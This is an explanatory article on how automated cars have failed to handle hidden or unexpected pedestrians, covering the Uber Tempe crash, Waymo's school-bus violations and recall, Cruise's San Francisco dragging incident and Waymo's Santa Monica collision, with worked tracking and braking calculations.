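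The agency named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed, through poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and too little effort to prevent complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and it had no safety division. It rarely reviewed the video of its operators, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. The NTSB also listed as factors that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did too little to supervise testing.

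Uber's new software could account for the possibility that any pedestrian might cross mid-block. It also kept an object's earlier positions when it relabeled the object. The company dropped the one-second pause, let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Testing resumed with two people in each car, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

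Uber then simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The simulated car recognized a pedestrian at 88 m, predicted that she would cross, began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, and avoided her. The company ran this test itself on a crash it already knew in detail. It also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause, but that was at 25 mph, where a car's detection range can be much shorter than at 45 mph.

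### A crossing that lasts about a minute

Expecting pedestrians anywhere is not enough to handle every unmapped crossing. When an American school bus stops to pick up or drop off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, and other drivers must stop. In Texas they must also stay stopped while the signals are on. Each stop in effect creates a crosswalk that lasts until the bus pulls away.

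The rule protects children whom the bus hides. A child who gets off at the curb and lives across the street walks around the front of the bus, out of sight of drivers coming up behind it. If a car overtakes with a gap of 1 m, the driver's eyes are about 2.4 m from the side of the bus. Suppose the child is walking 3 m ahead of the bumper and has 1 m to go before emerging past the side of the bus. By the formula used for the parked truck, the driver first sees the child when the front of the car is about 8 m from the child's path. A driver with a 1.5-second delay could stop in that distance from 10 mph, and an automated car with a 0.3-second delay could stop from about 20 mph. Oncoming drivers have a better view of the area in front of the bus, but the bus still hides children on the sidewalk who are about to cross.

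A crossing this brief cannot be on a map, so the car has to recognize it from the bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a list of questions the agency sent to Waymo, counts the signs and signals on a school bus as traffic control devices, the same category as a traffic light.

### Atlanta, Austin and the recall

The first incident to draw NHTSA's attention took place in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. A Waymo car with no one at the wheel came out of a side street facing the right side of a stopped bus, whose lights were flashing and whose stop arm was out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered right to clear the front of the bus, turned left across it, and drove away along its other side. On the way it passed close to students getting off, and it passed the long arm on the front bumper that keeps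 children from walking too close to the bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought earlier similar incidents were highly likely.

In a letter to Waymo dated November 20, Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses by the company's cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo wrote on November 5 that software updates were in place. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until its cars could obey the law. Education Week (2026) reported that the district was still making that request in January.

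Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA on December 10. It had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. With that software, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to let it through. The error was in prediction, as in Tempe, and came after the car had detected the bus and, in many cases, begun to yield to it.

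The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but none had to go to a workshop because Waymo had already sent out a software fix between November 5 and November 17. The fix stopped the cars from prioritizing traffic flow over staying stopped for a bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Because the rollout took several days, some of the cars in the district's five late violations may not yet have had the new software, so those violations are weaker evidence against the fix than they first seem.

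### After the fix

The later incidents are harder to explain that way. A school official quoted in Fox Business's *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* said that on December 1 a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more violations, on December 11, 13 and 19 and on January 12. The district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. A document filed with the Oregon Legislature quotes an official as saying that "another two or three violations" followed.

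The NTSB published its preliminary findings on the January 12 incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A bus had stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street, a four-lane road with no median, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

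Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff, who advise the cars in uncertain situations: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed.

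This failure differed from the one in the recall report, in which the software determined that the car was blocking the bus. Here the car stopped correctly, and a human agent gave it a wrong answer. Waymo's November fix could therefore have worked as intended without preventing this violation. The NTSB has not explained the agent's answer or named a probable cause. Its investigation also covers later incidents, including one on March 25 that Audacy reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, a researcher on the safety of automated cars, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

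On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006), an investigation into whether an earlier recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA will also examine what caused the later incidents.

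The query is not a finding that the fix failed. Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if they had become rarer, because the software that Waymo blamed was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot work out the rate. Austin's figures hint at a modest improvement. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that the district had counted about two dozen violations by mid-January. That means about five came in the eight weeks after its November letter, though schools were closed for part of that time.

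Education Week reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by January, in a count that began in May 2025. Waymo says the fault appeared only with the August software. If any of the nine happened before August, something else was also wrong.

Waymo replied to the query that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that violations have stopped, because a company is cited only if a camera or a witness records the pass and the authorities act on it. Schools were also closed for the summer during part of this period.

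The company also maintains that its cars handle school buses better than people do, a claim that Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported about the November update. Human drivers set a low standard. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street had human drivers, and the Austin district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

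A fair comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses each group met, and NHTSA has asked Waymo for its figure. Officials in Austin instead compare repeat violations. About 98 percent of the drivers the district cited in the first semester did not get a second citation, Fox 7 Austin reported, while Waymo's cars kept committing violations. This comparison treats the whole fleet as one driver, which is partly reasonable because the cars share software and a correction should reach all of them. But a fleet also meets far more school buses than any one person does.

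### Expecting a crossing and recognizing one

The crossing in Tempe was missing from the map because no one had thought of it as a crossing, and the ones in Austin were missing because they existed for only a minute. To handle the first kind, the software has to assume that a pedestrian might cross anywhere and that a mapped crosswalk only makes crossing more likely. Uber adopted roughly this approach after the crash. It causes some unnecessary braking for people who were going to stay on the curb.

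That assumption would not have been enough in Austin. The duty to stop for a school bus applies even when no pedestrian is in view, so the software has to detect the lights and the stop arm, determine whether they apply to its lane, and wait until they are off. Adding the district's list of bus stops to the map could show where a car should be careful but not when it may go, because a bus may be late or stop somewhere else.

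Both companies had also given their software a rule that usually works. Bicycles usually travel along the lane, and cars should usually keep out of a bus's way. The designers needed to decide what should happen when the evidence conflicted with the rule. Waiting for a school bus whose lights are off delays one car, while passing one whose lights are on can kill a child. A design that reflected this difference would require more than a single "No" from a remote agent before the car moved, particularly when its own cameras could still record the stop arms.

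Waymo argued in its recall report that the risk was limited because the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working while a car drove past a bus. Those sensors would have helped protect the student already in the road, but not a child still hidden in front of the bus.

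## A person lost from view under the car: San Francisco, October 2023

An automated car can also lose track of someone its sensors have already detected. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had been tracking a woman in San Francisco for more than half a minute when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove another 20 ft (6 m) with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

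The fullest account comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's review with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators. The review's speeds and times are precise because the car recorded them, but Cruise blacked out much of the description of its software, so the review is clearer about what the software did than about why.

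### The last eight seconds

The empty robotaxi waited at a red light in the curb lane, with the Nissan beside it on the left. Its lidar first detected the woman 38 seconds before the impact, and the software correctly classified her as a pedestrian and tracked her to the far side of the intersection. After the cars' light turned green, she walked into the crosswalk there against a "Do Not Walk" signal, from the robotaxi's right to its left.

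| Seconds before the robotaxi hit her | Robotaxi's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | 5.5 mph | She enters the crosswalk |
| 5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's |
| 4.7 | 15.0 mph | She stops there because of oncoming traffic |
| 2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| 2.0 | 17.6 mph | The robotaxi's software drops her track |
| 1.17 | 17.9 mph | She separates from the Nissan |
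| 0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 m ahead |
| 0.25 | 19.1 mph | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The robotaxi hits her |

The robotaxi sped up the whole time she was in its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software could also have foreseen the first collision. By 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi's impact, the paths it predicted for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a crash, but it checked them only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path and found none.

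Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could still have avoided her if it had requested braking the moment she landed in its lane. That assumes the software reacts instantly, but it took about half a second. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the car would have hit her at about 7 mph.

The robotaxi had far more room when the Nissan hit the woman. Judging by the recorded speeds, it was then about 23 m from where it later struck her, and it needed only about 7 m to stop. Exponent says that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with those distances. Its view of human drivers is more convincing, since they typically need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another second or so to brake, and they would have had 2.9 seconds in all. A driver who had slowed when the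 woman got stuck in the next lane would have had a better chance of avoiding her.

### A frontal impact classified as a side impact

The robotaxi's left front wheel ran over the woman 0.23 seconds after first contact, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after first contact. About 0.05 seconds after stopping, it started moving again to pull out of traffic and reached 7.7 mph.

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car still or made it pull over, depending on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred, and how severe it seemed. The software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person, so it did not matter at this stage that it had not kept classifying her as a pedestrian. It misjudged the location of the impact, which it took from its tracking data from just before contact.

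By then she was lying face down, so close to the front of the car that the car's body blocked most of the lidar's view of her. The lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent toward the next lane. From that leg, the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, so it pulled over to the outermost lane. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact.

The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software calculated that it had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. Exponent lists the map error as a contributing factor, and a correct map might have kept the car still even though the software had misjudged where the impact occurred.

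The wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. At 3.8 seconds after the impact, the traction control system reacted to the resistance of her body. At 5.8 seconds, the left rear wheel's rotation differed so much from that of the other wheels that the software treated it as a malfunction and began to stop the car, which came to rest at 8.8 seconds. Otherwise it could have gone on for up to 100 ft (30 m). The car had also sent a request for help to Cruise's remote assistance center in Arizona but did not wait for an answer. Staff there connected when it was already pulling over, in time to hear the bumps.

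### What the recall changed

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the driverless software. The remedy was an update to the "Collision Detection Subsystem", which detects an impact and selects the response. Cruise wrote that with the update the car would have stayed still on October 2, but did not explain how the new version locates an impact or decides whether to move. The report mentions no change to pedestrian tracking or to the prediction that let the car accelerate toward the crosswalk.

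Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, would cover that distance in five weeks to a year. Cruise staff had called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024) counters in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that it is quite foreseeable for a car to knock a pedestrian into another lane.

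The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) suspended Cruise's permit on October 24. The agency judged the cars unsafe for public operation and said that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement. Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false report and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the federal investigation after the company had ceased operating. Cruise had identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which five were collisions and three caused injuries. Cruise no longer has driverless cars on the road, so the update's performance can't be observed there.

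### How a tracker follows someone it cannot detect

A typical tracker repeats the same steps with each new frame of sensor data, often ten or more times a second. For every object it stores a position *p* and a velocity *v*, each with a margin of error. It first predicts where the object should be after a time *Δt*:

p′ = p + v·Δt

If the errors in position and velocity are *σₚ* and *σᵥ*, and the object does not accelerate, the error in the predicted position is

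σ′ = √(σₚ² + σᵥ²·Δt²)

The software then searches near *p′* for a new detection and, if it finds one, corrects the estimate, which reduces the error. Otherwise it keeps the prediction, and the error continues to grow. Suppose a pedestrian walks behind a bus when the tracker's estimates are accurate to within 0.3 m for position and 0.5 m/s for speed. The margin of error in position is about 0.6 m after one second and 2 m after four.

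Estimating a hidden person's position from their past movement works if they keep walking. The woman was moving at 2.6 mph when the Nissan hit her, so she would have walked 2 m in the 1.7 seconds before she separated from the car. The Nissan carried her roughly 17 m down the street in that time, if it held its speed. A tracker that only extended her earlier path would have placed her near the crosswalk. The position history that Uber's software discarded in Tempe would have helped there, but in San Francisco the history was a poor guide because the collision had just changed the woman's movement. To follow her, the software would have had to predict that the Nissan would carry her along.

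Once detections stop, the tracker also needs a rule for deleting the track. The simplest rule counts missed frames. At ten frames a second, a limit of three frames keeps an undetected person for 0.3 seconds, and a limit of 30 keeps them for three seconds. A better rule estimates the probability that the person is still there. If the detector finds a person who is present with probability *D*, each miss changes the odds as follows:

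new odds = old odds × (1 − D)

The right value of *D* depends heavily on occlusion. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) tested a camera-based detector on KITTI, a collection of driving recordings from Germany. The detector missed 3 percent of fully visible pedestrians and 27 percent of largely occluded ones. Those rates give *D* values of 0.97 and 0.73. For someone completely hidden, *D* is 0. Starting from a probability of 99 percent, the estimate falls like this:

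| Missed frames in a row | Fully visible | Largely occluded | Completely hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 96% | 99% |
| 2 | 8% | 88% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 66% | 99% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 34% | 99% |

This simplified calculation treats each miss as independent, although a detector that misses a half-covered pedestrian once will probably miss the same person again a tenth of a second later. It also ignores false alarms and the chance that the person walks away. Even so, it explains how a tracker that treats everyone as fully visible can delete a person behind a van within three frames.

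To avoid this, the software needs an estimate of how much of a person is covered. *Occlusion for Free* proposes comparing two ways of judging distance from a single camera image and treating disagreement as a sign of occlusion. The resulting score was higher for a heavily occluded pedestrian than for a fully visible one 91 percent of the time. Occluded pedestrians were farther away on average, but the score worked about as well within each distance band, so distance does not explain the result. The main test counted only pedestrians the detector had found, which left out many of the hardest cases. With hand-drawn boxes for all 709 pedestrians, the figure was 89 percent.

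A detector can also miss a person who isn't covered. A woman tumbling over the roof of a car looks unlike the upright pedestrians in most training data, so *D* for her was probably far below 0.97 even while she was in the cameras' view. Koopman suspects that Cruise had not trained its software on images of legs sticking out from under a car.

### How quickly detection fails

Pedestrians become much harder to detect in lidar data when few laser points hit them. *AmodalBox* (2026) describes a method that automatically labels objects in recorded data. On nuScenes, the method found 96 to 99 percent of pedestrians with at least 16 laser points on them, 63 percent of those with 6 to 15 points, and 15.6 percent of those with five or fewer. About 79 percent of the labeled pedestrians had 15 points or fewer. An older method, OpenBox, found 40.3 percent of pedestrians with five or fewer points but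 only 68 to 74 percent of those with 16 or more. Both distance and occlusion reduce the number of points, so these figures do not isolate the effect of occlusion.

*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) separates the effects of distance and occlusion. It measured how often a system that combines cameras and lidar placed a box within 4 m of each of 121,963 objects. The system found 96 percent of objects that were near and fully visible, and 33 percent in the worst combination of distance and visibility. The share found fell with occlusion at every distance, and with distance at every level of visibility. The test is generous, since a box 4 m off would be no use for deciding where a car has hit someone.

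Neither system was driving a car, and a model trained for a particular vehicle may do better. But both did worst on cases like a pedestrian with only one leg in the lidar's view.

### Ghost objects and lost people

Keeping every lost track would also be dangerous. If someone walks behind a van and into a shop, the tracker may continue to predict a pedestrian who is no longer there. Engineers call this a ghost object. A car that brakes for a ghost object may be hit from behind.

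Cruise was already under pressure over hard braking before the crash. NHTSA had opened an investigation into it in December 2022, which led to a recall of 1,194 vehicles, described in Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* warns that unexpected braking may increase the risk of rear-end collisions. Ghost objects are only one possible cause of such braking. Koopman treats the half-second before the robotaxi braked for the woman as part of the same tradeoff between avoiding false alarms and reacting quickly.

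Braking hard at 30 mph for a ghost, a tracked object that isn't really there, can cause a crash, but a stationary car that waits for one only holds up traffic. A tracker can therefore use different deletion rules in the two situations, and after a collision it can keep a track for every missing pedestrian until there is positive evidence that the space is clear. Koopman suggests waiting for a remote operator's approval before moving in such a case. That would have helped in San Francisco if the operator had enough video to judge and gave the right answer, but the remote agent in Austin gave the wrong one.

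### Networks that combine several moments

A tracker that works from a list of detections loses any evidence too weak to count as a detection. Many newer systems avoid this by combining data from several frames before deciding what counts as an object. A neural network converts each frame into a grid of numbers, called features, that describe the area around the car as if from above. It stores the grids from recent frames, shifts them to correct for the car's movement, and merges them with the latest one. A head visible in one frame and a foot in another may together be enough for a detection, even if neither would be enough alone. The scene memory that Leng and colleagues built is one example.

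Correcting for the car's movement lines up walls and parked cars but not people, who move on their own, so the network also has to learn how pedestrians move. It learns to remember someone who has disappeared from view only if the training data reward it, so Papais and colleagues added hidden road users back to nuScenes, raising the number of labeled boxes from 932,000 to 1.33 million. Their scoring allows a larger position error the longer someone has been out of view. They excluded abrupt maneuvers that happen out of view because nobody can reliably reconstruct them. A collision can cause such a movement, so a good score on this benchmark would be little evidence of how a system would perform in the San Francisco case.

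*iSEE* (2026) shows how these memories fail. It studies object permanence, the fact that things still exist when hidden, using a network that learns without human labels. In simulated videos, the network's estimate of a hidden object's position sometimes moved the wrong way, moved when the object was still, or stayed still when the object moved. Sometimes the network was already following the wrong object before the target disappeared. TEN, a comparison system, sometimes switched to another object while its target was still hidden. For a car, an estimate that stays still is especially risky, because the software would place a child behind the van when the child had already reached its front edge.

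### Free, filled or unknown

Occupancy methods show whether a sidewalk is empty or hidden, which a list of objects does not. They divide the space around the car into small cells. When a laser beam hits something, they mark the cells it crossed as free, the cell where it ended as filled, and the cells behind it as unknown.

In the classic version, each cell stores the logarithm of the odds that it is filled:

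L = ln(P / (1 − P))

Here *P* is the probability that something occupies the cell. An unknown cell starts at *L* = 0, which means *P* is 50 percent. Each observation adds a positive number to *L* if it suggests the cell is occupied and a negative number if it suggests the cell is free. A cell that no sensor can observe keeps its last value unless engineers make that value drift back toward 0. They often do, because a patch of sidewalk that was free five seconds ago may now be occupied. Choosing how fast the value should drift is much like choosing when to delete a track.

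Newer occupancy networks use patterns in their training data to estimate whether the cells behind objects are occupied. That can help with the far side of a parked car, whose shape is easy to guess. But the space behind a van is usually empty, so a network that has to choose between free and filled may learn to label it free.

Another advantage of occupancy is that the software does not have to identify an object. The Cruise car's software was not reliably classifying the woman, but the car braked because the software detected "occupied space" ahead and treated it as a possible pedestrian. As the car rolled forward, that space passed underneath it, where the car's body blocked the lidar. If the software had kept those cells marked as filled until a sensor showed they were empty, it would have had a reason not to move. Because of Cruise's redactions, outsiders cannot tell how the software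 represented the space under the car.

### People the car has never detected

The robotaxi had been tracking the woman for more than 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her, whereas an automated car may have no tracking data on a child behind a parked van.

If the car sees a person walk behind a van, the odds in the formula that someone is there start at perhaps 99 to 1. They stay there while the van hides the person, because *D* is 0, so the tracker only has to keep that estimate. If instead one parked van in 1,000 hides a child who is about to step out, the odds start at 1 to 999. Frames in which the car detects nobody leave those odds unchanged, because it would detect nobody whether or not a child was there, and a longer memory would not raise them.

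An occupancy grid marks the area behind the van as unknown whether or not a child is there. The planner still needs a rule for how likely a person is to be in such a place, how fast they might come out, and how much the car should slow down. Waymo's method of assuming hidden pedestrians at a crosswalk is meant to supply that rule.

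## A child steps out between stopped cars: Santa Monica, January 2026

On January 23, 2026, during morning drop-off at an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, a nine-year-old girl came out from between two cars waiting in a queue. A driverless Waymo traveling at 17 mph braked hard but still hit her. She fell, then walked to the curb. Waymo argued that an attentive human driver would have hit her at more than twice the speed its car did. Critics answered that a careful driver would have slowed down before she appeared.

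### The queue on 24th Street

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The agency based its preliminary findings on video from a school surveillance camera and the car.

The Waymo, with no one inside, had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left from Pearl Street onto 24th Street and drove north. Five vehicles were waiting in the opposite lane for the stop sign at the corner. The girl got out of the last one through its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She went to the front of her car and crossed quickly between it and the next vehicle in the queue, a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV that stood between her and the approaching Waymo.

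The car hit her near its right headlight. She was crossing from its left, so she had already passed most of its front. She would probably have cleared the car with another half meter or so, perhaps a fifth of a second at a run.

The Waymo stopped almost at once and stayed in its lane. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco should also have waited, though the Waymo's situation was easier because nobody was underneath it.

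The NTSB reported that the girl had minor injuries and was not taken to a hospital, but the police called the crash a "non-injury collision" in a statement carried by WRGA News (2026). The police also said that she crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

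### Double parking and the speed limit

Some early accounts differ from the NTSB's. When NHTSA opened investigation PE26001 on January 28, it wrote that the child had run from behind a "double parked SUV". Waymo's crash report to the agency, which appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), instead places the SUV in the opposing travel lane, where other vehicles were stopped, which matches the queue the NTSB describes. NHTSA also mentions several double-parked vehicles nearby, so the SUV may have been confused with them.

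The difference between a single double-parked SUV and a queue of cars beside a school matters for what the software could have recognized. At half past eight in the morning, the cars in that queue have children in them, and any of their doors may open.

The other dispute is about whether the car was speeding. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* (2026) reports, based on a visit to the school, that the limit in front of it was 15 mph, and concludes that a car going 17 mph was speeding. The NTSB later placed the collision about 40 ft (12 m) beyond the end of the 15 mph zone, in a part of the school zone where the limit was 25 mph.

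The car may have been over the limit moments earlier, and Newton thinks it probably was (*NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*), but the published facts do not establish it. The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside the slow zone. The car had recently turned a corner and may still have been gaining speed. If it left the zone at exactly 15 mph, a gentle acceleration of about 1 m/s² would have brought it to 17 mph by the time the girl appeared. The agency's preliminary findings reach no conclusion on whether the car was speeding, although Newton says the agency found no evidence that it was.

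The signs mark a fixed slow zone, but the drop-off queue changes length every morning. On January 23 the queue extended past the end of the zone, and the girl got out there. Software that relies only on the posted limit to decide when to be cautious may speed up at the end of the zone while children are still getting out of cars beyond it. Nobody outside Waymo and the investigating agencies knows whether that happened here. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave in school zones "and neighboring areas".

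### A model driver who never looks away

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* reports that the company's car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo calculated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph, so the lower speed could determine how badly a child is hurt.

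The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's NIEON model, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Waymo defines NIEON as a driver who is neither sleepy nor drunk and looks through the windshield at the road ahead for the whole conflict. No real person manages that all the time, so Waymo regards NIEON as a higher standard than the average driver.

The model has to estimate when such a driver would react. According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety*, older research mostly timed people who had been told to respond to a set signal, such as a sound or a brake light. In traffic there is often no clear signal, and people react faster to some events than to others. A fixed reaction time therefore overestimates how long people take to react in sudden emergencies and underestimates it in gradual ones.

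Waymo measures reaction time from the moment of surprise, when events contradict what the driver expected. The reaction time depends on how quickly the situation develops, so the modeled driver responds faster when the car ahead brakes hard without warning than when it slows gradually. On 24th Street, a driver who expected the lane to stay empty would be surprised when the girl came past the side of the Suburban. A second part of the model then chooses the braking or steering.

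The company based the timing on naturalistic driving studies, which record people on ordinary trips. It then put NIEON into simulations of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Where the simulated car had entered a conflict, NIEON avoided 62.5 percent of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75 percent. NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent and Waymo's software by 93 percent.

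Those percentages could have come from as few as eight or sixteen crashes, in which case the software's lead came from only one or two of them. The exercise also compares two simulations, so it does not test whether real attentive drivers would brake when NIEON does. Whether they would depends on how well the timing model fits the driving data.

Waymo uses the same benchmark to check new software releases. Its staff stage scenes on a test track, including one with a cyclist who comes out from behind a parked truck. They recreate the scenes in simulation and change the positions or speeds of the other road users to make an emergency more likely. Then they compare the software's response with NIEON's.

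The comparison for Santa Monica likewise gives the human driver the same starting situation as the Waymo, including its speed. The definition of NIEON doesn't cover how fast the driver should approach a place where someone may be hidden. Waymo calls the model peer-reviewed and has published reviewed papers on the method, but it has not published the calculation behind the 14 mph figure, including the reaction time and braking it assumed.

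### About one mile per hour

Waymo's speeds are enough for a simple estimate of how much slower the car would have had to go. If a car brakes at a constant rate *a* over a distance *s*, its speed falls from *u* to *v* according to

v² = u² − 2as

By the company's own figures, 2as for the Waymo is 17² − 6² = 253 mph². The estimate needs only this product, not the braking rate and distance separately. A car that began braking at the same place and at the same rate would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been going at most √253, or 15.9 mph, which is about 1 mph slower than the Waymo was going.

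For the modeled human, 17² − 14² = 93, which gives a speed of 9.6 mph. That figure is too low, because a slower driver also covers less ground before braking and has more room left. Correcting this means assuming that both cars brake at 7 m/s² and that the automated car takes 0.3 seconds to react, the values used earlier for stopping distances. The Waymo would then have covered 2.3 m before braking and 3.6 m while braking, so it was about 5.9 m from the girl's path when she came into view. To hit her at 14 mph, the human driver must have started to brake 0.6 seconds after she appeared, 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo.

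With those values, the automated car could have stopped from 16.2 mph and the attentive driver from 13 mph. The table gives the estimated impact speed for other approach speeds, with a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react added for comparison:

| Approach speed | Automated car, 0.3 s delay | Attentive driver, 0.6 s delay | Driver with 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph | 25 mph |
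| 20 mph | 13 mph | 19 mph | 20 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph | 17 mph |
| 15 mph | stops | 10 mph | 15 mph |
| 12 mph | stops | stops | 12 mph |
| 7 mph | stops | stops | stops |

The row for 17 mph supports Waymo's claim. If anything, Waymo's model overestimates how well a human driver would have done. Drivers react in about 0.6 seconds when they expect trouble, but average 1.3 seconds on everyday trips. At 17 mph the car would have reached the girl in under 0.8 seconds, so an average driver would not have started braking before hitting her.

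The rest of the table supports the critics. A driver who reacts in 0.6 seconds because they expect a child to run out would probably also have slowed down. At 12 mph that driver stops in time, even with slower reactions than the Waymo's. The comparison instead combines an alert driver's reaction time with the approach speed of someone who isn't expecting a child.

Rounding in Waymo's speeds could move the 15.9 mph figure by about half a mile per hour either way. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, which slightly favors the slower car because it has more time to brake within the same distance. The estimate also assumes that the slower car is in the same place when the girl appears. A car that had slowed earlier would have been farther back, with more room to stop. But if she had come out when the car was only 2 m from her path, it would have had to be going no faster than 8 mph to avoid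 hitting her. The 1 mph difference therefore applies only to this collision, and driving 1 mph slower past every queue would not prevent most others.

### Caution before anyone appears

Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, argues that the car should be compared with a careful and competent human driver who adjusts to the risks already apparent, rather than judged from the moment the child appeared. NHTSA's description of the scene lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, all near a school at drop-off time. Koopman considers a child appearing from in front of one of those vehicles an ordinary event for a Friday school drop-off. He adds that a pedestrian coming out from behind an SUV will almost always appear suddenly.

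Koopman says models like NIEON are useful for measuring how a car responds to a conflict, but do not cover cases where the car fails to respond to a risky setting. He thinks Waymo should have been especially careful near schools, or avoided them at drop-off, because its cars were already under investigation for passing stopped school buses.

Waymo's own research supports him on the value of early caution. In the first study of the Chandler crashes, Waymo's simulated car prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without an urgent maneuver, for example by slowing down to let another vehicle turn. The comparison with NIEON left those cases out because they never became emergencies.

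In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Koopman adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes but older drivers have much better safety records. The evidence on age is more mixed than that. Drivers over 60 in the Massachusetts simulator study looked most carefully, but their age group was no safer on real roads than drivers in their early twenties. An automated car could both approach slowly and react quickly.

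It is unclear whether the Waymo had already slowed down. It was going 8 mph below the 25 mph limit, and at 25 mph it would have hit the girl at about 21 mph by the estimate above. It may have held its speed down because of the queue and the children, or it may still have been accelerating to 25 mph after the turn. Koopman acknowledges that outsiders do not know whether Waymo's cars adapt to such scenes. He assumes that the company told the most favorable story it could, so he gives it no credit for caution it did not mention. That inference is reasonable, but the company's silence is weak evidence of what the car did.

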